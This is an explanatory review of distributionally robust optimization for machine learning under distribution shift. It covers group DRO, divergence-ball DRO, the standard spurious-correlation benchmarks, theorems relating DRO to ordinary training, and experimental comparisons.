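# Does distributionally robust training improve performance under distribution shift? The evidence

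## What is distributionally robust training, and what would count as an improvement?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method of training machine-learning models for use on data that may differ from their training data, a difference known as distribution shift. Such shifts are common. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a group that was rare in the training data may be common among users. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data. DRO starts from a set of distributions that the model might meet in use, and picks the model that does best on the worst of them. Researchers have tested since the late 2010s whether this improves performance under distribution shift, and their results disagree, partly because "robust training" and "distribution shift" each cover several things.

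The idea comes from operations research. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work defined the set of possible distributions by such summary statistics. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always included some that weren't worth guarding against. In the 2010s researchers turned to sets containing every distribution within some distance of the observed data, and machine learning adopted this version.

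### From the average to the worst case

Take N training examples, each an input x with a label y, and write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on one of them. In classification the loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

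DRO puts a worst case in its place:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; R(\theta, Q)$$

Here Q is one candidate test distribution, R(θ, Q) is the model's expected loss on an example drawn from Q, and 𝒬 is the uncertainty set, the set of all candidates. We can treat the supremum as a maximum here. The formula takes each model's highest expected loss over the distributions in 𝒬 and selects the model for which that loss is lowest.

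If the uncertainty set contains only the training distribution, DRO and ERM are the same. A larger set covers more shifts, but it also includes distributions that will never occur, and the model gives up some performance elsewhere to protect against those too. The worst-case expected loss that training minimizes is an upper bound on the model's expected loss under any test distribution in the set. This bound does not imply that the DRO model beats the ERM model on every distribution in the set, and it does not apply to distributions outside the set.

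### Divergence balls and groups

Nearly everything therefore depends on the choice of the set, and two families account for most of the experiments.

Divergence-ball DRO allows every reweighting of the training examples that stays within a fixed statistical distance of equal weights. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give exact definitions for the two usual cases. Let q₁, …, q_N be non-negative weights that sum to 1; under ERM each equals 1/N. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α caps every weight at 1/(αN). To make the loss as high as possible, one gives the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weights are used up, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, no weight may exceed 0.01, and the 100 worst examples share all of it. An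 equivalent formula makes the effect on training visible:

$$\min_{\eta} \; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0)$$

Examples with a loss ℓᵢ below the threshold η contribute nothing to the model's next step.

Chi-squared DRO has no cap on single weights. It limits their total squared departure from equality, requiring that

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (Nq_i - 1)^2 \le \rho$$

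for a chosen radius ρ. Dropping half the examples and doubling the weight of the rest uses up a radius of 0.5. The reweighting that CVaR selects at α = 0.1 would need a radius of 4.5. To train with either objective at scale, Levy and colleagues compute the worst-case weights within each small random batch and take a gradient step with those. This gives a slightly biased estimate of the full objective, though in their experiments the bias became negligible at batch sizes as small as 10.

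Neither ball accounts for which reweightings are plausible. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warned that a broad ball can produce overly pessimistic models, and used prior knowledge to narrow the set. They treated the training data as a mixture of m known groups, usually one for each combination of class and some attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. In group DRO, the uncertainty set is every mixture of these groups. The proportions can take any values, including 100% for one group. But with four groups, only three numbers can vary freely, compared with a few thousand for a ball around a few thousand examples.

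The worst mixture is always a single group. Write L_g for the expected loss on group g. The loss on a mixture with proportions q_g is the sum of the q_g L_g, which is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. With two groups at losses 0.2 and 1.0, an even mixture has loss 0.6, a mixture with nine tenths of the second group has 0.92, and the second group alone has 1.0. (When two groups tie for the worst, mixtures of them are equally bad, but no worse.) Group DRO thus minimizes the loss of the worst group:

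$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

The formulation has not changed since. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes the same argument for clinical data in which patients are grouped by the combination of tests they received. The proportion of patients in each group reflects what doctors happened to order when the data were collected, and it may change as practice changes.

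The matching measure on test data is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any single group. It can be far below the average. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a standard image-recognition network) with ERM, and it correctly classified 94.8% of the test photographs in one dataset but only 41.1% in the worst group. Training cannot maximize worst-group accuracy directly, because accuracy counts right and wrong answers and so changes in jumps. Training instead replaces accuracy with a continuous loss, and the choice of the worst group with adjustable group weights, as *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes.

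### The group DRO algorithm

In principle one could measure the loss of every group at each step and train only on the worst. An earlier algorithm worked roughly like that, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings. Theirs keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes the weights gradually. It begins with a weight for each group, normally equal, and repeats the following steps:

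1. Draw a group at random, each with the same chance, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q × loss), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of the example's loss, scaled by the group's new weight and the learning rate.

In practice the algorithm works on batches of examples, so that several groups can change weight at once.

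Suppose two groups start with equal weights of 0.5 and have current losses of 0.2 and 1.0. The step size is 0.1, the value Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used for their comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The first weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.02) ≈ 0.510 and the second 0.5 × exp(0.1) ≈ 0.553. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.063, gives weights of about 0.48 and 0.52. The model's update then counts the second group slightly more than the first.

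One update changes the weights very little, but the growth compounds. If the losses stayed the same, the second group would have a weight of 0.69 after ten updates and 0.98 after fifty. Normally, the extra weight lowers the second group's loss, so its weight then grows more slowly. For convex losses, which linear models typically have, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the error of the averaged solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, where they could only report that the algorithm behaved well. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training over the same number of passes through the data.

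Group DRO weights each group according to its loss, regardless of its size, while simple reweighting fixes the weights in advance, usually in inverse proportion to group size. A rare group that is easy to learn therefore gets a large weight from reweighting and a small one from group DRO, although for convex losses some fixed weighting can produce the same model as group DRO. When a network is large enough to fit every training example, all the group losses fall close to zero and the weights have almost no effect, which is why regularization matters so much to group DRO.

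### The four standard datasets

Most tests of group DRO use the same four datasets. In each, an attribute that should not matter is correlated with the label in most of the training data but not in every group. A model that relies on this spurious correlation will fail in the groups where it does not hold.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
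|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
| CivilComments, four-group version | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 (toxic, no identity mentioned) |

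Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. (Idrissi and colleagues print the same four counts but appear to have swapped the names of the birds.) Some of the species labels were wrong, and newer work such as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version.

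The other three consist of real photographs and text. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to produce contradictions by adding a word such as "never" or "nobody", so 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

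CivilComments holds reader comments on news articles. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, scores models on 16 groups of these comments: toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, including Muslim, Black and female. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and the smallest has 520 comments in the test set. Idrissi and colleagues trained models with group DRO on the coarser groups in the table, which record only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. A model may therefore be trained on one set of groups and tested on another.

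### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Koh and colleagues describe both training and test data as mixtures of domains, where a domain might be a hospital, a camera or a demographic group. In a subpopulation shift, the test data contain only domains that were present in training, but in different proportions. The usual aim is low error on the worst domain. The four datasets above all test this kind of shift. Group DRO was designed for it, and its uncertainty set consists of different mixtures of the known groups.

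In a domain shift, the test domains are absent from training. One WILDS dataset has tissue images from five hospitals, and none of the training images come from the test hospital. Group DRO can treat the training hospitals as groups, but its worst-case bound covers only mixtures of those hospitals, and a new hospital with different staining methods may not resemble any such mixture. Performance is also usually measured differently, by average error on the new domains. Some problems combine both kinds of shift. For satellite images, Koh and colleagues train on years before 2013, test on 2016 and later, and measure performance in the worst-performing region of the world.

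Third, the relation between inputs and labels may change, so that the same input deserves a different label. Koh and colleagues mention that what people regard as toxic shifts over time, but they did not study this change. If a phrase appears in the training data only with the label "non-toxic" and readers later find it offensive, reweighting the old examples cannot reproduce the new data, so neither a divergence ball nor a mixture of groups contains the new distribution.

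Group DRO assumes that the distribution within each group stays fixed, but a subpopulation shift can change that too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. After a shift of the minority group in CelebA, one method that had been slightly ahead on the original test lost about 34.7%.

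### What a fair test needs

To show that robust training improves performance, researchers must compare it with ordinary training under conditions that favor neither. Published comparisons often don't meet this standard. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that papers proposing a new method typically compare it with a limited set of alternatives, using their own choice of datasets, network designs and training procedures, so the reported gain often depends on the set-up.

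A fair comparison first requires tuning every method with equal effort. Learning rate, regularization strength and stopping point can all change worst-group accuracy, and a method with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky result. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. Sagawa and colleagues searched the same grid of regularization strengths for all their methods, and restricted the search over a setting that only group DRO has so that group DRO would not benefit from extra attempts.

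The methods should also have the same labels. Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example and ERM does not, so a direct comparison cannot separate the benefit of the worst-case objective from the benefit of the group labels. Separating them requires a baseline that uses the labels more simply, for instance by giving rare groups more weight or by discarding examples from common ones. Validation data, which researchers use to choose settings, can also supply group information. Idrissi and colleagues selected every method, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. That treats the methods equally, but it assumes labels that a practitioner may not have. The Waterbirds validation set helps even more, because half the birds in each class appear on each background, although the training set is heavily skewed. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds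 to get stable settings, and acknowledged that tuning would be noisier with skewed validation data. Delzer and Bender argue that such splits overstate how robust the methods are in practice, and kept the spurious correlation in their own validation data.

A study should report both average and worst-group accuracy, because improving one can lower the other, and it should define the average. For example, the Waterbirds test set has the same artificial balance as the validation set, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data. A plain average over the test images would give a different number.

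Finally, worst-group accuracy is noisy because it is measured on few examples. The smallest CivilComments group has 520 test comments. For a model that is right on 60% of them, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 50 examples, it would be about 7 points. A lead of one or two points on such a group, from a single training run, is not evidence of an improvement.

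## When does a robust objective choose the same classifier as ordinary training?

If two training methods select the same classifier, even a fair comparison will find no difference between them. In classification, divergence-ball DRO and ERM come close to selecting the same classifier. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved three theorems about this and ran experiments on eight small datasets.

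Their argument depends on the difference between the training loss and the 0–1 loss used to count errors afterwards. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Training minimizes a surrogate such as cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the model is.

Hu and colleagues cover divergence balls in general. Write r(x, y) for the non-negative weight of an example relative to its training probability, so that the weights average 1. In their ball, the weights must satisfy

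$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[f(r(x,y))\big] \le \delta$$

where p is the training distribution and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared ball, with a radius δ equal to twice the ρ of the earlier definition. Choosing f(r) = r log r gives a ball in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions.

### Worst-case error rises with ordinary error

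Suppose a classifier gets a fraction e of the training distribution wrong. Every wrong example has a loss of 1 and every right one a loss of 0, so the worst-case weights need not distinguish between two wrong examples. Averaging the weights over all the wrong examples, and separately over all the right ones, leaves the reweighted error unchanged. Since f is convex, it cannot increase the divergence either. Only two weights remain to be found. If the error after reweighting is q, the wrong examples have weight q/e and the right ones (1 − q)/(1 − e). For the chi-squared ball, the constraint then simplifies:

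$$e\left(\frac{q}{e}-1\right)^2 + (1-e)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}-1\right)^2 = \frac{(q-e)^2}{e(1-e)} \le \delta$$

The largest q that satisfies it is the worst-case error:

$$q = e + \sqrt{\delta\, e(1-e)}$$

This holds for errors up to 1/(1 + δ), where q reaches 1. For any higher error, the ball contains a distribution on which the classifier is always wrong, so the worst-case error stays at 100%. With δ = 0.5, the threshold is an ordinary error of two thirds.

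In the formula, q depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error e, and it rises with e. Theorem 1 extends this to every f-divergence, meaning every ball defined by a convex f as above. A classifier whose worst-case error is below 100% has a lower worst-case error than another classifier exactly when it has a lower ordinary error. The theorem holds for any model class and for errors measured on a finite training set. Any classifier with the fewest training errors therefore also has the lowest worst-case training error, a consequence that Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) restate in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*. The reverse can fail only when worst-case error has reached 100% and classifiers tie at that value. Likewise, a researcher who chooses the regularization strength by worst-case error in such a ball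 will choose the one with the lowest ordinary error.

For example, suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%. Classifier A is wrong on 5% of the large group and 55% of the small one, or 10% overall. Classifier B is wrong on 12% of each. In a chi-squared ball with δ = 0.5, A has a worst-case error of 0.10 + √(0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31, and B has 0.12 + √(0.5 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 0.35. Divergence-ball DRO therefore picks A, as ERM does. A KL ball with the same δ also favors A, with worst-case errors of about 50% for A and 53% for B. By worst-group error, B is much better, with 12% against 55%. Enlarging the chi-squared ball never makes B's worst-case error lower than A's. B's reaches 100% at a radius of about 7.3 and A's at 9, after which the two are equal.

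DRO chooses A even though the ball with δ = 0.5 contains distributions on which B is much better. One of them raises the small group's share from 10% to 31% and changes nothing within the groups. On that distribution, A is wrong on about 21% of examples and B still on 12%. But DRO evaluates each classifier on the distribution in the ball that is worst for that classifier. B's worst distribution gives almost three times the usual weight to the examples B gets wrong, whichever group they belong to, so B gains no advantage from performing equally across groups.

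### What changes with a surrogate loss

The equivalence might fail in practice because training uses a surrogate loss, but Theorem 2 shows that it still holds in an idealized setting. The Bayes classifier for a distribution predicts the most probable label for each input, so no classifier makes fewer errors on that distribution. A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if minimizing it over all possible functions gives the Bayes classifier. The logistic, hinge, exponential and softmax cross-entropy losses have this property.

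The theorem assumes such a loss. With two classes, the loss must depend only on the margin, which is the label (coded as +1 or −1) times the model's output. If there are more classes, renaming them must leave the loss unchanged. The theorem also assumes that f is differentiable, that the model class contains every measurable function, and that training uses the true distribution instead of a sample. Under these conditions, every robust solution predicts the same labels as the Bayes classifier of the training distribution, except perhaps on inputs that have zero probability under the worst-case distribution. At least one robust solution matches the Bayes classifier on those inputs too.

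The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an input is a dog 60% of the time and a cat 40% of the time, and the robust model predicts "cat". With a calibrated loss, this prediction can be optimal only if the worst-case weights make "cat" the more probable label, which requires weighting the cat examples more than 1.5 times as heavily as the dog examples. But a model that predicts "cat" has a higher loss on the dogs than on the cats. Moving a little weight from cats to dogs would raise the expected loss, and it cannot increase the divergence because it brings the two weights closer together. This contradicts the assumption that the original weights were the worst case.

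Real training has a finite sample and a limited model class, and here Theorem 3 gives a weaker result. Write ŷ for the model's output. A loss is steeper than another loss ℓ if

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat{y}} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{y}}$$

for some function h that is non-negative, never decreases and is not constant. The steeper loss reacts more strongly to examples on which the model already does badly. For instance, at margin m the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) has slope −1/(1 + eᵐ), and the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ has slope −e⁻ᵐ. Dividing the second slope by the first gives 1 + e⁻ᵐ, which is e raised to the logistic loss, so the exponential loss is steeper with h(ℓ) = eˡ, writing l for ℓ in the exponent. At a margin of 3, where the model is confidently right, the slopes are almost the same, −0.050 and −0.047. At a margin of −3 they are −20.1 and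 −0.95.

By Theorem 3, each stationary point of the robust problem on the training sample (parameters at which the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. The worst-case weights at that point never decrease as the loss increases, so they can serve as h. In a KL ball they are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where the radius and the losses determine γ. If γ is 1 and the original loss is logistic, the steeper loss is the exponential loss up to a constant factor.

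The theorem covers any differentiable loss and any model that outputs a single number, including a deep network for binary classification. When the loss is convex and the model is linear, the stationary point is the global minimum of both problems. Hu and colleagues also proved that steepening a convex, calibrated margin loss produces another convex, calibrated loss, provided examples on the decision boundary keep some weight, which they always do in a KL ball. Divergence-ball training is then ERM with a different classification loss. It still optimizes for the best classifier on the training distribution but is more sensitive to outliers, a weakness that also affects large models.

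*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) summarizes the 2018 result as a collapse of DRO to ERM under classification losses, when nothing but the divergence limits the weights. That is accurate for the 0–1 loss. For surrogate losses it is too strong outside the idealized setting, because a linear model trained with the exponential loss can have a different decision boundary from one trained with the logistic loss. Theorem 3 does not rule out such differences, or even that some of them reduce errors after a shift, but it removes the main reason to expect an improvement. (Large networks can also make the two methods agree by fitting every training example, which is a separate mechanism.)

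### Tying the weights together by group

All three proofs rely on being able to weight each example separately. Hu and colleagues proposed restricting this by having the user divide the data into groups and giving all the examples in a group the same weight. As in group DRO, only the proportions of the groups can then change, but in this method they must also stay within the ball. The user might group examples by class, by a finer category such as the type of flu, or by the time and place of collection.

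For a chi-squared ball small enough that no weight would become negative, the worst-case error of this group-structured version is

$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p_z\,(R_z - R)^2}$$

where R is the ordinary error, R_z the error in group z, and p_z that group's share of the training data. The second square root is the standard deviation of the error across groups. The earlier formula has the same form, with √(e(1 − e)) in this place, which is the standard deviation of the 0–1 loss across individual examples. That quantity is the same for any two classifiers with equal ordinary error. The spread across groups can differ between them, so the objective can now prefer a classifier that makes more errors overall.

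In the example, A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 across the two groups, and B's error is the same in both. With δ = 0.5, the worst-case error is about 21% for A and 12% for B, so the robust objective selects B. It does so at any radius above about 0.018, the radius at which the small group's share can rise from 10% to 14%. If the shares can take any values, the method is group DRO, and the worst-case errors are 55% for A and 12% for B. If each training example is its own group, the method becomes divergence-ball DRO again.

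Group-structured training can also be equivalent to a form of ERM. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* cites a 2022 result by Slowik and Bottou that a calibrated form of DRO is equivalent to ERM on a reweighted mixture. Unlike a steeper loss, however, reweighting changes the distribution that the model fits, and the best classifier for a new mixture of groups may well differ from the best one for the original data.

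### The experiments of 2018

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, divergence-ball training and group-structured training on six datasets from the UCI repository (a public collection of mostly small datasets), the MNIST handwritten digits and a collection of newsgroup posts. They used linear models with cross-entropy loss and δ = 0.5, chose the regularization strength by cross-validation, and averaged the results over 50 random train-test splits. In the main comparison, each class was a group. They computed the worst case from the test errors, using the least favorable change in class proportions inside the ball.

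The table gives the results for the KL ball, in percent. "Ball" is divergence-ball training and "groups" is group-structured training.

| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Ball | Groups | Worst case over class proportions: ERM | Ball | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
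| Phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Newsgroups | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

On Adult, a set of 32,561 census records, divergence-ball training and ERM gave nearly the same ordinary and worst-case errors. Group-structured training raised the ordinary error by 3.4 points and lowered the worst-case error by 11.3. Its worst-case error was lower than ERM's on all of the eight datasets except satimage.

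Divergence-ball training had higher worst-case error than ERM on five datasets and lower on two, blood and letter. The gain on blood is doubtful because the dataset has only 748 examples and the standard deviation across splits was 10.6 points, larger than the 8.8-point gain. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a chi-squared ball, ERM did slightly better on blood (47.4% against 49.1%), while divergence-ball training was still slightly better on letter (25.6% against 26.5%). But the advantage on letter depended on which shift they measured. In another experiment, they merged the letters into two classes and used the original letters as groups, and training with the KL ball gave a worst-case error of 60.1%, against 52.1% for ERM.

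Their measurements of the loss help explain these results. On Adult, divergence-ball training cut the worst-case cross-entropy in the KL ball from 1.28 to 0.69, as intended, but raised the average cross-entropy from 0.33 to 0.65. A model that assigns both classes a probability of 50% on every example has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 on each one, so no reweighting of the examples can raise its average loss. Divergence-ball training seems to have moved the predicted probabilities most of the way to 50% while leaving nearly all the decisions unchanged. On blood, the average loss was 0.69, so the predictions probably depended on tiny departures from 50%, which would explain the large variation between splits.

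The success of group-structured training is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the test used the same groups, divergence and radius as the training. Hu and colleagues say they expected it. Their results show that tying the weights together changes which classifier training selects. But without a baseline that simply gave rare classes more weight, the results cannot show that a worst-case objective was necessary to get the benefit.

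### Regression, limited models and finite samples

The theorems are discouraging for divergence-ball DRO because classification uses one loss for training and another for testing. Regression usually uses the same loss for both, such as the squared error. Theorem 3 still applies there, but the steeper loss can produce a model that is more robust as measured by the test loss. Hu and colleagues warn that such a model will be very sensitive to outliers, so users should first check their data for outliers.

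The same reasoning applies to classifiers when people use the predicted probabilities and not only the decisions. An insurer that sets prices from the predicted probability of a claim loses money on a confident mistake even if it never assigns anyone to a class. If its costs follow the cross-entropy, the reduction from 1.28 to 0.69 on Adult is a gain in the worst case, but its average loss would almost double.

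Experiments are still needed to tell whether the two objectives choose the same classifier when a limited model class is trained with a surrogate loss. Theorem 1 applies to limited classes, but only when classifiers are ranked by their number of errors, and training with a surrogate loss may not find the classifier with the fewest errors. Theorem 2 requires an unrestricted class.

A robust objective can also require more training examples, because small errors grow the most in relative terms. In a chi-squared ball with δ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 1% can become 8%. To keep the worst case at 1%, the ordinary error must be about 0.02%, and finding a classifier that good takes many examples. Aigner-Horev and colleagues worked out how many for the Cressie–Read divergences, a family that includes chi-squared. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, the number of examples needed to reach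 a worst-case error of ε at a fixed chi-squared radius grows in proportion to 1/ε² as ε becomes small, compared with 1/ε without the robustness requirement. If no classifier is perfect, ε measures the excess over the lowest achievable worst-case error. The number of examples then grows as 1/ε² with or without the robustness requirement, up to logarithmic factors, but a larger radius requires more data.

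Ordinary ERM achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors, so for classification error in such a ball, the robust guarantee requires more data but not a different training objective. The analysis does not extend to KL balls, where a low error rate can grow much more. With δ = 0.5, for example, an error rate of 1% can become 22%. How many examples KL balls require is still an open problem.

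## What happens when worst-case training is run without known groups?

Group DRO protects only labeled groups. Many datasets have no group labels, either because companies don't ask users for their ethnicity or first language, or because nobody knows in advance which groups a model will perform poorly on. Divergence-ball DRO doesn't need group labels, and it still limits the loss on every group above a chosen size.

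Suppose that group g makes up a fraction p_g of the N training examples, and that p_g is at least α. The distribution of this group alone gives each member a weight of 1/(p_g N) and everyone else zero. Since 1/(p_g N) ≤ 1/(αN), these weights respect the cap that defines CVaR at level α, and the worst case over all permitted weights is at least as high:

$$L_g(\theta) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)$$

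The bound holds for all such groups at once, including ones nobody has thought of. The user only has to supply α. A large enough chi-squared ball gives the same protection. For groups that make up at least 10% of the data, a radius ρ of 4.5 suffices, though the published proofs use a more conservative 40.5.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. Classifiers A and B from the earlier example are both wrong on at least a tenth of the data, so at α = 0.1 the CVaR of their 0–1 loss is 100%, although their worst-group errors are 55% and 12%. The bound is more informative with the continuous losses used in training. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, expect it to be tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them. It is loose when a group with a low average loss contains many hard examples, because DRO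 then focuses on those examples instead of the worst-off group.

### Successes with small models

Hashimoto and colleagues studied systems that companies retrain on their own users' data. If a minority gets poor predictions, some of its members leave, the next training set contains fewer of them, and the next model is less accurate for them. In each round of their simulation, a group keeps a share of its users equal to the model's accuracy on it, and gains 1,000 new ones. The two groups start at the same size. One linear boundary classifies both accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone is right only 50% of the time on the other. Under ERM with logistic regression, chance differences between the groups grew, and in most runs accuracy on the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Chi-squared DRO kept that accuracy at about 80%. Even with a minority of 1%, DRO classified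 75% of its members correctly.

They also built a text autocomplete system from bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. The training data were 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five different proportions. For each proportion, they trained one model with ERM and one with DRO. A thousand crowdworkers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one model, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, and slightly lowered both for the majority.

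This is a better test than most because people judged the output. But the retention figures come from stated intentions and a simulation, and the workers retyped assigned tweets rather than writing in their own dialect. Under DRO the minority was also more satisfied than the majority, probably because the workers particularly valued completions of slang. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a preference that the training loss does not measure.

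*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) shows how CVaR can give a good compromise between groups without group labels. Suppose 90% of a population has measurements scattered around 0 and 10% around 1, with the same Gaussian noise, and we want a single estimate with low squared error. ERM gives the average, 0.1. With unlimited data, the CVaR estimate approaches 0.5, the value that minimizes the worse-off group's loss, as α shrinks to zero. The advantage depends on the groups being different. If one linear model is correct for the whole population and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, ordinary least squares is already optimal for the robust objective.

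Duchi and Namkoong's simulations used linear models. In one, they trained classifiers on 100 examples and then rotated the true decision boundary in the test data. ERM had the lowest average loss without a rotation, and the most robust of three DRO settings had the lowest after a large one. However, they measured the hinge loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A less confident model would have a lower loss after a large rotation even if it made the same decisions, so the result does not establish that DRO made fewer errors. In a regression where the effect of one input changed in 5% of cases, more robust settings lowered the 90th-percentile loss and slightly raised the average. Duchi and Namkoong report that DRO also often did better on real tasks: recognizing typewritten digits after training on handwritten ones, predicting crime, and classifying photographs of dogs into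 120 breeds.

With deep networks, computing the exact worst-case weights would require the current loss of every training example before each step. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, avoid this by storing the last loss computed for each example. They draw examples with probability proportional to exp(βℓ), where ℓ is the stored loss, which is the same form as the worst-case weights in a KL ball. With β = 1, an example with a loss of 3 is drawn about 7.4 times as often as one with a loss of 1. The method takes little more computation than ordinary training.

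They applied it to outlining brain tumors in MRI scans and gave each scan a Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. The interquartile range of the scores fell by 2% for two tumor regions. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the scores and can shrink without any improvement in the worst quarter.

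### Weak and unstable results on larger datasets

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested CVaR and chi-squared DRO on larger datasets and found both methods weak and unstable. They used three classification tasks:

- COMPAS, with 5,049 training records of criminal defendants, where a two-layer network predicts who will reoffend within two years. The four overlapping groups are white, other, male and female.
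- CelebA, with a ResNet-18 and 16 overlapping groups.
- CivilComments, with BERT, a language model from 2018, and 16 overlapping groups.

Training used no group labels, but the best checkpoint for every method, including ERM, was chosen by worst-group accuracy on group-labeled validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals over 10 runs (5 for CivilComments). The last column gives the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs (passes through the training data) on CelebA. DORO is the paper's modified version of DRO.

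| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments | Variation during training, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 | 21.5 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 | 19.1 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 | 16.8 |
| Chi-squared DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 | 13.0 |

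Unmodified DRO had mixed results across the three datasets. It was slightly worse than ERM on COMPAS and about equal on CivilComments. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 14 points, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8% with CVaR and 83.9% with chi-squared DRO.

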